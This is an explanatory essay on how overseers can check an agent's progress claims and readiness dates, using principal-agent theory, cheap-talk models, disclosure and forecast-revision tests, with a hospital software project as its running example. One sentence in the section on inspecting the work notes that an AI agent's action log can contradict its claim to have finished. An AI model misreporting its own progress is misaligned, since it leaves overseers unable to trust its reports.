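# How overseers verify an agent's self-reported progress and readiness dates

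## Why an overseer cannot simply believe a readiness date

An overseer (economists say "principal") delegates work to an agent, which may be a person, a team, a company or an AI system. The agent does the work and reports on it, and the overseer must judge those reports. The overseer usually has to plan around the work before it is finished, and so relies on a readiness date, which is the agent's statement of when the work will be complete or fit for use.

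Suppose a hospital hires a software team to replace its appointment system. The team says it needs six weeks, and it gives the same estimate six weeks later and again after twelve. The hospital's manager can wait, send someone to look at the software, hire another team, or cancel and keep the old system. Waiting makes sense if the team really is six weeks from finishing, but it is a costly mistake if the team is a year away. Her decision should depend on how much work remains, not on the money already spent, but she has only the team's word for how much remains, and the team has been wrong twice.

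### Hidden effort and hidden ability

A team has private information, meaning things it knows about the work that its manager cannot observe. Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Moral Hazard* (2005) uses this gap to define the agent as the one who can distinguish situations that look the same to the principal. The gap can last until very late in a project. According to *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* in MIT Sloan Management Review, some members of the US Congress said they had heard as late as September 2013 that the health-insurance website HealthCare.gov was on track. The site barely worked when it launched on October 1. An outside consulting firm had warned of many of the problems in late March.

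Economists classify such gaps by what the overseer cannot see. If the manager knows the programmers are good but cannot tell how hard they are working, she faces moral hazard, or hidden effort. If the programmers knew from the start that they were not up to the job but she did not, she faces adverse selection, or hidden type. Rasmusen adds a case that fits progress reports especially well, in which both sides start equally ignorant and the worker learns the truth once he begins. For example, the hospital's team may have found out in its third week that the old patient records are a mess and kept quiet. Rasmusen calls this moral hazard "with hidden knowledge", though he concedes that some economists would call any misreporting adverse selection.

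Replacing the team helps the manager if the problem is ability and the next team is more capable. It helps much less if the problem is effort, because the next team will work under the same terms and be just as tempted to slack off.

An overseer who can see progress clearly still cannot be sure how hard the agent is working. *Optimal Project Management* (2026) models a project whose progress everyone can see at every moment, while the agent's effort stays hidden. Progress is partly random, so a slow month may mean the agent was idle or unlucky, and the principal has to tie pay to progress without knowing which. The hospital's manager is worse off because she can see neither effort nor progress.

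Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that both problems carry over to AI agents. A user may not know beforehand whether a general-purpose assistant can do a specialised task, and may be unable to tell afterwards whether it did the task well. The law of agency obliges a human agent to tell the principal material facts that he knows or should know, but Kolt points out that what an AI system "knows" is an open scientific question. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* reports finding only two economic theory papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, after a search that included asking several contract theorists. The vocabulary of hidden effort and hidden type still applies to AI agents, but particular results about the best contract may not.

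### Progress claims and readiness dates

The team's reports contain both progress claims and readiness dates. A progress claim describes how much of the work is done, such as "patients can now book online" or "the old records are in the new database", and someone with access and enough skill could check it today. A readiness date is a forecast, so nobody can show that "six weeks" is false when the agent says it. If the system isn't finished by then, the agent may still have believed the date when he gave it. An overseer can therefore catch an agent in a false progress claim, but can only judge a date by the reasons behind it and, later, by whether the system was ready on time.

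A claim such as "two-thirds done" is partly a forecast, because it divides the work done by the work done plus the work remaining, and the work remaining has to be estimated. A team that has worked for twelve weeks and expects to need six more is 12/18, or 67 per cent, finished by its own estimate. If it actually needs eighteen more, it is 12/30, or 40 per cent, finished. *Optimal Project Management* describes progress as the gradual resolution of uncertainty about how much effort the project still needs. On that view, a team can work hard for a month and make no progress because it has discovered a month's worth of new work.

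Software managers call an exaggerated estimate of the completion rate the "ninety percent" syndrome. *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management* lists it among the common ways of glossing over a project's state. Someone can report finished work accurately and still exaggerate the completion rate by underestimating the total work.

### Three explanations of a wrong date

When a date turns out wrong, the agent may have made an honest mistake, misreported on purpose, or given a date without knowing when it would be ready. The hospital's manager hears the same report in all three cases and can't tell from it which one occurred.

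Honest error is common even where nobody gains by it. Its usual form is what psychologists call the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a task will take although they know that similar tasks ran late. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes an experiment in which psychology students predicted when they would finish their honours theses. The researchers asked for realistic predictions late in the year, when the students already knew their projects well. Seventy per cent overran, and the average student took 55 days, 22 more than predicted. One mechanism is that people plan by imagining the work going smoothly. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) notes that completion plans normally resemble best-case scenarios. The remedy for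 this kind of error is information about how long comparable work has taken, which a sincere agent has every reason to welcome.

According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, an agent has a motive to misreport deliberately only if its interests differ from the overseer's. Deception is more likely when the agent also knows more than the overseer, when the two differ in their willingness to take risks or in how far ahead they look, and when no particular person is accountable for the result. Computer-game companies, for example, release titles often enough to learn how long a game takes, yet they keep announcing release dates that they miss. According to the article, the announcements serve to keep customers from buying a competitor's game. Historical averages won't solve this problem, because the agent already has them. It helps to change what the agent gains and loses by its report, for instance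 by making it bear part of the cost of an overrun or by subjecting its forecast to independent review.

Sometimes the agent does not know the date either. Perhaps nobody can say how long the hospital's records will take to untangle until somebody has tried, and the team gave a date because the manager asked for one. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a similar category, bad luck, in which one of the project's large uncertainties resolved the wrong way. They note that managers typically give this explanation for a poor outcome, which is a reason to treat it with some caution. But when it is true, a penalty will not produce knowledge that nobody has. The sensible step is to commission a short piece of work that settles the biggest unknown and then set a new date. Until then, a wide range is a better answer than a single number.

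A wrong date can be a lie or an honest mistake. Researchers have argued about which is more common, mostly over the costs of large public works, though the reasoning applies to schedules too. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies megaprojects, held that forecasters "cook" their figures to get ventures started. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who first described the planning fallacy with Amos Tversky, put more weight on sincere optimism. In *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2021) says the two eventually agreed on "both", with optimism explaining most of the error when stakes are low and misrepresentation taking over when political pressure is high. One consultant told him of asking an engineer why cost estimates always came in low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". *Biased project status reports*, a survey of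 91 information-systems professionals in government agencies, is consistent with this account. It found that they were more likely to slant their reports on projects that were large, important and weakly controlled.

But honest errors can also produce consistent overruns, which weakens part of the statistical case for deceit. Flyvbjerg had argued that honest errors should scatter evenly around zero, so a consistent run of overruns points to something else. *Optimism bias in project appraisal* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) shows that selecting projects by their estimates can create overruns even when the errors are unbiased. Suppose two teams each need ten weeks, and each is equally likely to estimate eight or twelve, so their estimates are right on average. An overseer who hires whichever team names the earlier date will hear "eight" three times out of four. The accepted estimate therefore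 averages nine weeks, and the work runs a week late on average, although neither team lied or was biased. In a simulation based on 461 proposed Swedish transport investments, Eliasson and Fosgerau added random errors to the costs and benefits and picked the 100 projects that looked best. The chosen projects overran their costs by about 15 per cent on average when the errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, and by about 30 per cent when it was 0.5. Average overruns in the studies they cite range from zero to 50 per cent.

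Eliasson and Fosgerau note that this does not prove forecasters honest. It removes one argument for dishonesty but does not rebut the direct testimony. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a study of 234 rail and road projects in which deliberately slanted forecasts were among the stated main causes of inaccurate traffic forecasts for 25 per cent of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Rail schemes typically compete for discretionary grants, whereas road money tends to arrive in blocks. Selection of this kind also explains a first missed date better than it explains a third, because the hospital chose its team once, based on the first "six weeks", and has not been picking among rival bids since.

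Before reading any report, an overseer can roughly guess whether optimism or misreporting is more likely by asking how much practice the agent has had and what it gains from being wrong. Flyvbjerg and colleagues sort forecasters this way. Meteorologists forecast well because they get quick, clear feedback and have no reason to lie. Small business owners have good reason to predict their own prospects accurately but little practice, so their errors are large but mostly sincere. If the hospital's team has never built an appointment system and is paid by the week, the manager should expect both optimism and misreporting.

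A wrong diagnosis has serious consequences. A manager who sends hostile auditors to a sincere team because she thinks it is lying may create the concealment she suspected. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that in a study of state government projects, staff obstructed distrustful auditors, who then searched harder. If she mistakes a dishonest team for an optimistic one, she will give it statistics it has no use for. And an agent penalized for missing a date nobody could have known will learn to give a very late one next time.

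### Misreporting in both directions

Most of the concern about progress reports is that they are too optimistic, and agents have a clear motive to make them so. *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (2022) models an overseer who continually decides whether to keep funding a project and relies on the agent to report which stages are complete. The agent benefits while funding continues and, in the basic version, gets none of the eventual profit, so it wants the overseer to postpone the irreversible decision to stop. A team in that position has reason to sound nearly finished, because people seldom cancel a project that is six weeks from completion.

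Agents also understate how much they have done or how soon they can finish. A team that could finish in four weeks may ask for eight, to have spare time or an easy target to beat. A team that is paid by the week and finishes early may delay reporting it. The agent in *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* can likewise postpone disclosing a completed stage. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's summary of records from 56 experienced software project managers, status reports were biased 60 per cent of the time, and optimistic bias was more than twice as common as pessimistic bias. If every biased report was either optimistic or pessimistic, over 40 per cent of all reports were too optimistic and somewhat under 20 per cent were too pessimistic.

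The simplest defence, adding a fixed margin to the agent's date, can work well when the agent is known to be optimistic. Flyvbjerg relates that NASA's administration told its engineers their $10 billion estimate for the Apollo programme assumed everything would work. The engineers raised it to $13 billion, the administration asked Congress for $20 billion, and Apollo came in on budget. But if an agent has already padded its date, the margin makes the error worse, and an agent that expects the margin can shorten its date to cancel it out. The overseer therefore needs to know whether this agent is likely to give dates that are too early or too late, which the date alone does not show.

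### Where else an overseer can look

A readiness date establishes little on its own, so the overseer needs evidence besides the agent's word, and there are four possible sources.

A manager who knows nothing about software can still learn from the pattern of the reports. When the team says "six weeks" for the third time, the manager has evidence about its estimates that wasn't available the first time, whatever the team's motives. The manager can also look at the team's incentives: who pays for a delay, what happens to the team if the hospital cancels, and whether a different contract would make it easier for the team to tell the truth.

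The overseer can inspect the work itself if she has access to it and the competence to judge it. For an AI agent, this includes the log of its actions, which sometimes contradicts its claim to have finished. She can also ask other people who know the work. Abraham Lincoln turned to General McClellan's subordinates in January 1862 because he could not learn from McClellan when the army would move. MIT Sloan Management Review similarly advises executives to ask people at several levels close to the project, and to trust a status report more when they all confirm it. Their agreement is weaker evidence if their jobs all depend on the project.

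## Why reports are vague and how to make them checkable

If the hospital's manager asks when the appointment system will be finished, the team may answer "nearly ready" or "a few more weeks". If she puts this down to sloppiness and insists on an exact date, she may learn no more than she did from the vague answer, because a conflict of interest limits how much of an unchecked report she has reason to believe.

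### How much an overseer can believe

A report is cheap talk if the agent can make it without effort or penalty and the overseer cannot check it. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). An agent knows a fact that the overseer does not, and sends her a message. She then makes a decision that affects them both. Both want the decision to depend on the fact, but the agent wants it shifted somewhat in one direction.

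Suppose the appointment system needs between 0 and 10 more months. The team knows the exact figure, and the manager considers every value equally likely. She wants to plan for the true figure, but the team wants her to plan for one month more so that it has time to spare. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between her plan and the plan it wants, so missing by two months is four times as bad as missing by one. On a scale where ten months equal 1, the team's bias, the extra month it wants, is 0.1.

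Complete honesty cannot last here, because if the manager took the team's figures at face value, a team with four months left would say five. Once she learned to subtract a month, the team would say six. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an adviser who favours military intervention and so exaggerates a conflict's seriousness to the president.

The team can still be honest if it can give only two reports, "under three months" and "over three months". A manager who believes the report plans for the middle of the reported range, which is 1.5 or 6.5 months. The team compares those two plans with the one it would prefer.

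| Months left | Plan the team wants | Distance from 1.5 | Distance from 6.5 | Message the team prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 | under three months |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | either |
| 5 | 6 | 4.5 | 0.5 | over three months |

The team would like to exaggerate by one month, but switching messages moves the manager's plan by five. If the team has less than three months left, switching would overshoot the plan it wants by so much that it prefers to tell the truth. The dividing line has to be at three months. If it were at five, the manager would plan for 2.5 or 7.5 months, and a team with 4.5 months left would falsely say "over five" because it wants her to plan for 5.5, which is closer to 7.5 than to 2.5.

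Finer messages don't work with this bias. Wolitzky (2024) derives the rule for the dividing lines in *Lecture 4*: a(n+1) = 2a(n) − a(n−1) + 4b, where a(n) is the nth line and b is the bias. Each range must therefore be longer than the one before it by four times the bias, which here is four months. Two ranges of three and seven months fill the ten months exactly, but three ranges would need more than 0 + 4 + 8 = 12 months. If the bias is 2.5 months (0.25 on the unit scale) or more, even two ranges don't fit, and no message is credible.

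Reports can be more precise when the conflict of interest is smaller. The condition in *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) allows three messages once the bias is below one-twelfth of the scale, or about 25 days in this example. With a bias of half a month, the dividing lines between messages fall at about 1.3 and 4.7 months. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof that such divisions exist, but repairs the proof and confirms the theorem.

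So some reports are vague because a conflict of interest keeps more precise ones from being credible. This vagueness hurts the team as well as the manager. In the example, two honest messages cut the manager's typical planning error (the root mean square) from 2.9 months to 1.8, and Wolitzky notes that with losses of this kind both sides prefer the more informative pattern. But demanding a single figure wouldn't help her, because the team could say "eight months" whenever more than three remain, and she would learn only that more than three remain.

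The hospital's team probably has the opposite bias and wants to sound closer to finished than it is. Reversing the calculation puts the cutoff at seven months. "Over seven months" is bad news but fairly precise, while "under seven months", which the team would rather report, could mean anything from tomorrow to almost seven months away. An overseer should therefore expect an optimistic agent's good news to be vaguer than its bad news.

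The model also assumes that the team knows exactly how much time it needs and that the manager knows the size and direction of the team's bias. Real teams often say "a few more weeks" because they don't know, so vagueness alone is poor evidence of concealment.

### When talk conveys nothing

Communication can always fail, even when the agent's bias is small. In the outcome economists call babbling, the agent says the same thing whatever the truth is, and the overseer ignores it. A team that would say "six weeks" at any stage of a project is babbling. Neither side can fix this alone, because the manager is right to ignore the team, and the team gains nothing by reporting carefully to a manager who ignores it.

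Theory gives some reason to expect more informative reports. Wolitzky describes a result by Chen, Kartik and Sobel that picks out the most informative outcome in examples like this one. The result needs two assumptions. The first is that either lying leaves the agent slightly worse off, or there is a small chance that the agent is simply honest and the overseer simply trusting. The second is that a longer true delay never leads to a shorter reported one. Wolitzky adds that it is unclear how much could be shown with only one of these assumptions.

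Reports are much less informative if the agent wants the overseer to believe the same thing whatever the truth is. In *Cheap Talk*, Sobel (2007) writes that messages can be informative only if agents in different situations want different decisions. Otherwise they would all send whichever message worked best. He says this rules out informative cheap talk about quality, and job applicants' claims about their own ability fail for the same reason. A team that only wants to avoid cancellation will try to sound nearly finished whether it has one month left or ten, so the manager can learn nothing by asking how close it is.

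The hospital's manager may still learn something by asking the team to compare two parts of the work. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale and doesn't care which good the buyer chooses, so he can credibly say which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds. The manager could ask whether online booking or the transfer of old records is further along. She can believe the answer only if both answers suit the team equally well, which they won't if she plans to cancel the project when the records are behind. Wolitzky also doubts that such honesty is robust, because any small preference may sway an agent who is otherwise indifferent between two answers.

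### Evidence that an agent can show

In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) points out that people usually communicate through several channels, and that misreporting is costly on some of them. The team can say booking works, but it can also let the manager try to book an appointment. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which the agent can withhold information but cannot lie about it.

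*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates that second case with a seller of boxed apples. Each box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may say nothing, but any label he attaches must be true. If he writes "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. If he attaches no label, she concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. Economists call this argument unravelling, because sellers with the fullest boxes disclose first, which lowers what buyers expect of unlabelled boxes, so sellers with the next fullest disclose too, and so on down to the empty box.

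*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion for a salesman whose reports may be vague but never false. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman withholds nothing that matters. For an overseer, this suggests treating a missing test result as a bad one. If the appointment system has ten parts and the team can demonstrate any part that works, a demonstration of only six suggests that the other four don't work.

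How much an agent reveals depends on which facts it can prove. Sobel shows that an agent who wants to look better than it is will reveal everything if it can prove "at least this much", but that being able to prove "no more than this much" gives it no new way to communicate. Working software proves that at least that much of the work is done, so a demonstration is the right kind of evidence for a team that wants to sound advanced.

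But the argument depends on the overseer knowing that the agent has something to show. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can verify even the claim "I have reported everything I know", and he leaves open what happens when she can't. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not earnings. One reason is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

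Suppose there is an even chance that the hospital's team has run a full trial and knows how long it needs, again somewhere between 0 and 10 months. The team wants to sound close to finished. If it says nothing, the manager cannot assume the worst, because half of all teams would have nothing to report. She expects a silent team to need about 5.9 months. A team whose trial shows it needs less than that will report the result, and one that needs more will keep quiet and pass for a team that hasn't run a trial. If she were 90 per cent sure that the team had run a trial, she would expect about 7.6 months from a silent team, and if she were certain, ten. She can therefore make silence more informative by requiring a trial on a fixed date, after which the team can no longer excuse its silence by saying it hasn't run one.

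Unravelling can also fail when senders are unsure what their audience wants, as *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) discusses. A team that doesn't know whether the manager cares more about speed or cost can't tell which of its results she would welcome. Unravelling can fail, too, when the overseer's attention is limited. Milgrom finds that a salesman facing a buyer who can take in only a few facts shows her the most favourable ones. If a team has an hour to demonstrate its software, the manager should either assume that whatever the team leaves out is no better than the weakest thing she saw, or choose for herself what to look at.

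### Turning "nearly ready" into a checkable claim

Grossman mentions a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world. Grossman says this is hard to verify, because "what does 'best' mean?" "Nearly ready" is hard to verify for the same reason. Suppose that on 1 May the hospital's team says the system is nearly ready and needs about six weeks. The manager can restate this as a claim that she could later find to be false.

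The manager and the team first agree on a test that defines "ready". Staff will try to enter 500 real appointment requests from the previous month in the new system and look up 200 old patient records. The system is ready if at least 495 requests go through without the team's help and all 200 records are complete and belong to the right patient. With this test, the manager doesn't have to judge the program's code, which she can't do. Grossman makes a similar point about cars, saying that a buyer can hardly assess how a car is built but can easily see whether it breaks down. A test like this works only if poor systems fail it more often than good ones, so twenty easy bookings would not be enough.

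Next they name the person who runs the test. If the team runs it, the team can repeat it until it passes or choose requests it knows will work. The head receptionist should run it instead, using requests and records she draws at random that morning. She should run it on 12 June even if the team says it isn't ready, because the manager learns more from a failed test on a known date than from a postponed one.

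The manager then asks for probabilities at several dates instead of one readiness date. The team says the system has a 30 per cent chance of passing by 12 June, 60 per cent by 1 August and 85 per cent by 1 November. The remaining 15 per cent covers later dates and failure. She now knows that the team thinks it will probably miss its six-week date. If closing the old system too early would do serious damage, she should keep it running until at least November. Percentages also let an honest team express its uncertainty precisely, unlike "a few more weeks".

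The team can still misstate these percentages without penalty, and the manager cannot verify them directly. One missed date does not refute a 30 per cent forecast, but a long run of forecasts can show whether things the team calls 30 per cent likely happen about 30 per cent of the time. Paying the team for accurate forecasts can give it a reason to state its real beliefs. Because a track record takes time to build, the manager also needs something she can check sooner.

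The manager asks the team what she should be able to see in a month if the work is on schedule. The team proposes a demonstration of the booking screen, but a team that was badly behind could probably manage that too. They agree instead that the team will transfer all of one clinic's old records by 1 June, and the receptionist will check a random sample of 100. Suppose the manager thinks the team is equally likely to be on schedule or far behind, and that it would pass this check 80 per cent of the time if it were on schedule but only 20 per cent if it were far behind. A pass then raises her confidence that the work is on schedule from 50 to 80 per cent, and a failure lowers it to 20. If a team that was far behind would also pass 80 per cent of the time, the result would leave her confidence at 50 per cent.

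Finally, they write this down before anyone knows the result. If 490 of the 500 requests go through, the team will be tempted to call the system 98 per cent successful and essentially ready, although it has failed the test. They should also agree in advance what happens if the hospital's own network breaks down that day, and who settles a dispute. The team's claim, the second half of which could be proved false within a month, now reads: "There is a 30 per cent chance that the system will pass the receptionist's test by 12 June, and one clinic's records will be in place by 1 June."

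A written test may lead the team to concentrate on whatever it covers and neglect the rest. Drawing the test cases late makes it harder for the team to prepare for particular bookings, but it doesn't test functions that nobody thought to include. The manager should therefore base the test on what the hospital will do with the system.

### When "ready" changes its meaning

An agent can keep its date by changing what the date refers to. Suppose the team announces on 10 June that the system is ready, but means only that new patients can book at one clinic, with the old records to follow in "phase two". The project is officially two days early, but the hospital still can't switch off the old system. The manager should ask when the system will pass the original test. If the answer is mid-October, the readiness date has slipped by four months.

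When the work shrinks, the readiness date should also move earlier. If the team expected the records to take four of the six weeks, dropping them on 1 May left two weeks of work and a mid-May readiness date. Finishing on 10 June means two weeks' work took nearly six. A manager who looked only at the original date would miss this delay.

People often have good reasons to change what a project should deliver. A hospital that ordered a booking system may close a clinic or decide that it needs telephone booking first. A change is easier to trust if the overseer asked for it, or if the agent proposed it before anyone knew that the original target would be hard to meet. If every earlier change made the target easier, and they tended to come just before a deadline, the agent is probably using them to avoid missing its date. The overseer should also check whether the system will still let her do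 what she wanted it for. If the hospital can still retire its old software, it has lost little by giving up a feature nobody used.

These signs can't settle every case, because a justified change may also involve slippage. The team may find that the old records are too damaged to convert and sensibly suggest that clerks retype them. If the hospital can't open the new system without those records, its readiness date has still moved. The manager doesn't have to decide whether the team is honest to handle this. She keeps the original definition in every report, with its own current date, beside any new definition and the reason for it. She removes the original only when she decides that the hospital no longer needs what it described.

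## What a repeatedly revised date shows

The hospital's manager can compare the team's readiness dates as long as "ready" keeps the same meaning. The team first expected to finish in week 6, then in week 12, and now expects to finish in week 18. She can't judge the software, but she can ask how often an honest and competent team would have to revise its date like this. The answer depends largely on what kind of work is left.

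### Why honest revisions are unpredictable

Suppose the team is about to open the old patient records for the first time. If the records are clean, the system will be ready in 4 weeks, and if they are a mess, it will take 12. The team thinks these are equally likely, so it forecasts the average, 8 weeks. After looking at the records, it will move the date 4 weeks earlier or 4 weeks later. The team knows it will revise the date but not in which direction, and the two possible revisions average to zero.

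If the team expects to add two weeks to its date next month, it should add them today. When a forecaster makes full use of what he knows, the expected value of his next forecast, given what he knows now, equals his current forecast. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale.

The property applies to averages, and many teams report something else. A six-week job can run a year late but can't finish a year early, so the most likely date usually falls before the average one. A sincere team that always gives its most likely date will therefore postpone that date more than it brings it forward. Before the manager draws conclusions from the revisions, she should ask whether "six weeks" is the team's average, its most likely figure or its hope.

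### Nordhaus's test

The economist William Nordhaus turned this property into a test. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, asked whether one revision predicts the next. The usual version fits this equation to a forecaster's record:

revision now = a + b × previous revision + random error

For a forecaster who uses all the information in his past forecasts, a and b are both zero. If b is positive, one postponement tends to lead to another, as when a team learns that it needs ten more weeks but admits to them two at a time. If b is negative, the forecaster tends to revise too far and then partly reverse the change. If a is positive, the date drifts later regardless of the previous revision.

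*Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts* (Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates, 2003) shows why the test works. The error in today's forecast equals the sum of the revisions still to come, because the last revision brings the forecast to the actual result. If past revisions can't predict that error, they can't predict the final revision either, and, working backwards, the same argument applies to each earlier revision. A good series of forecasts should therefore approach the truth along a "spiky" path. A smooth path suggests the forecaster was slow to use what he knew.

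Professional forecasters often fail the test. Nordhaus applied it to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and in 50 of his 51 tests, revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones. Later results are more mixed. *Analyzing Fixed-event Forecast Revisions* (Franses, Chang and McAleer, 2011) collects estimates of b from about −0.5 to 0.5. US government forecasts of the corn crop averaged 0.40, while a British institute's forecasts of national output averaged −0.41. Economists usually read a positive b as a slow reaction to news and a negative one as an overreaction, but the paper shows that different mixtures of formal modelling and personal judgement can produce the same coefficient. A manager who finds a predictable pattern therefore knows that the team's dates could have been better, but not whether the team was stubborn, hopeful or dishonest.

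The manager also has very little data. She has two forecast revisions, while Nordhaus and Durlauf had about 1,200 for *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, considers pooling revisions from several events when each supplies only a few. The manager could do the same if the team has built ten other systems and somebody kept the old forecasts for them.

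Even a long series from one project can mislead the overseer, because a single late shock makes every earlier forecast wrong in the same direction. Bakhshi and colleagues studied forecasts of British inflation by about 70 fund managers, who revised them monthly for up to two years. The average forecasts were persistently too high for six of the seven dates. The researchers warn that a run of errors for any one date is not evidence of irrationality, because only the average across dates counts. Similarly, a fire in the hospital's server room a week before completion would make all the team's dates look too early.

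### When an honest date keeps slipping

A manager watching one project sees its date revised only while the project is unfinished, which is when the news has been bad. This selection effect is largest when the whole project depends on one breakthrough.

Suppose the old records are in an undocumented format, and the new system can't open until somebody works out how to read it. Each month the team has a 1 in 12 chance of succeeding, so the average wait is 12 months. A failed month teaches the team nothing about the next one. After the first month there are two possibilities:

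- With probability 1/12 the team has succeeded, and the date moves from month 12 to month 1, which is 11 months earlier.
- With probability 11/12 it has failed and still faces an average wait of 12 months, so the date moves to month 13, one month later.

The average revision is (1/12 × −11) + (11/12 × 1) = 0, as it should be for honest forecasts. Yet the manager will nearly always see the date slip by a month. The chance that it slips every month for a year is (11/12)^12, so about 35 per cent of honest teams in this position would say "about a year" at the start and again a year later. If she ran Nordhaus's test on such a project before it ended, she would find a steady drift of one month per month and wrongly reject the forecasts, because the sudden success that balances the drift comes only at the end.

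An honest estimate of the remaining wait can even grow when durations are heavy-tailed, meaning that very long ones are fairly common. Suppose the chance that a task lasts more than t months is 1/t², for any t above 1. A task that has already lasted t months will, on average, last another t months. After three months, an honest team estimates three more. If it is still working at month 6, it estimates six more, and its date moves from month 6 to month 12. Most teams never have to revise their date this way, because three-quarters of the tasks that reach month 3 end before month 6.

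One reason an expected wait grows is that people learn how hard a problem is by failing to solve it. Say half of all unknown formats are easy, with an average wait of 3 months, and half are hard, with an average wait of 21 months. The team can't tell which kind it has, so it first estimates 12 months, the average of the two. After six months without success, the chance that the format is easy has fallen from 50 per cent to about 15. The average remaining wait is now about 18 months, so an honest estimate of the finish date has moved from month 12 to month 24.

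### When the work has many steps

Now suppose the project consists of twelve consecutive steps that take a month each on average. The average wait is again 12 months, but here a slip means that progress was slower than expected. In a typical quarter the team finishes three steps and the date doesn't change. If it finishes two, the date slips by a month. The date slips by the full quarter only if the team finishes no steps.

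If steps finish at random times, averaging one a month, the chance that none finishes in three months is e^−3, or about 5 per cent. The chance of two such quarters in a row is e^−6, or about 0.25 per cent.

| How long the date has slipped by a month every month | Chance with one breakthrough | Chance with twelve steps |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 77% | 5% |
| Two quarters | 59% | 0.25% |
| Four quarters | 35% | 0.0006% |

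Smaller delays are common even with twelve steps. The date has a 42 per cent chance of slipping by at least a month in the first quarter.

The manager should ask what work remains before she decides what the slippage means. If the team has given her a list of twelve routine tasks and its date has slipped by two quarters, something is almost certainly wrong with the list, the assumed pace or the reports. The team may reply that all the work depended on solving one hard problem. That may be true, but she can compare it with the earlier reports. A team waiting for one breakthrough could not accurately have reported steady progress towards it, and should have told her it had a small chance of success each month instead of giving her a date. If the team has been finishing steps while the date slipped one month per month, it must have been adding steps as fast as it finished them. She can check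 this by asking for the list of remaining tasks as it stood at each report.

The 5 per cent figure assumes that the steps are independent and that the team knows the pace of the work. If all twelve steps depend on the same unresponsive supplier, the project is a one-breakthrough project, even if the plan lists them separately. Teams rarely know the pace of unfamiliar work.

Suppose instead that the team is 90 per cent sure that steps average one month and gives a 10 per cent chance to an average of three. Its honest starting forecast is 14.4 months. The chance of a first quarter with no finished step is about 8 per cent, and the chance of two in a row is 1.6 per cent, more than six times what it was when the team knew the pace. After one empty quarter, the team should raise its probability of the slow pace from 10 to about 45 per cent and its forecast of the remaining time to nearly 23 months.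 The forecast completion date therefore moves back by more than 11 months after a delay of only three.

Overseers can usefully check the hospital's reports for estimates of remaining time that stay the same as dates pass. A team that is still learning how slow the work is should lengthen its estimate after a long stretch without results. If it says "six weeks" again after six weeks without results, it is behaving as though it learned nothing in that time. That is right when the work depends on a single breakthrough with a known, constant chance of happening, but for most other work an unchanged estimate is more suspicious than a longer one.

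### Probabilities that move too much

If the team states probabilities as well as dates, the manager can use another test, from *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021). A rational person changes her mind because she has learned something, so on average she should become more certain. Someone who swings back and forth without becoming more certain is probably overreacting to noise or forgetting what she knew before.

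To measure this, let p be the stated probability that the system will pass its test by some fixed date. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and zero when the outcome is known. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. This is because, if p changes to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q), which averages zero because the martingale property makes the average of q equal to p. By the time the outcome is known, total movement should therefore have averaged p(1 − p) at the starting value of p.

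Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with a person who wants two heads from two coin tosses. She starts with a probability of 0.25. If the first coin lands tails, her probability drops to 0, with movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, her probability rises to 0.5 and then goes to 0 or 1, with total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

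Now suppose the hospital's team gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, and then fails the test, which takes the probability to 0. Movement is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.52. Initial uncertainty was 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the team's forecasts moved more than three times as much as a rational forecaster's would on average.

Even with this much movement, one path is weak evidence. A team that said 0.8 and then failed without ever revising its forecast would have a movement of 0.64, and an honest forecast of 0.8 ends in failure one time in five. More generally, movement can't be negative, so if it averages 0.16, it can reach 0.52 at most 31 per cent of the time (0.16/0.52). In the 2019 version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin give a formula for how much movement would justify rejecting a single path with 95 per cent confidence. For a forecast that starts at 0.8, the threshold is about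 2.2, or some two dozen swings between 0.8 and 0.5.

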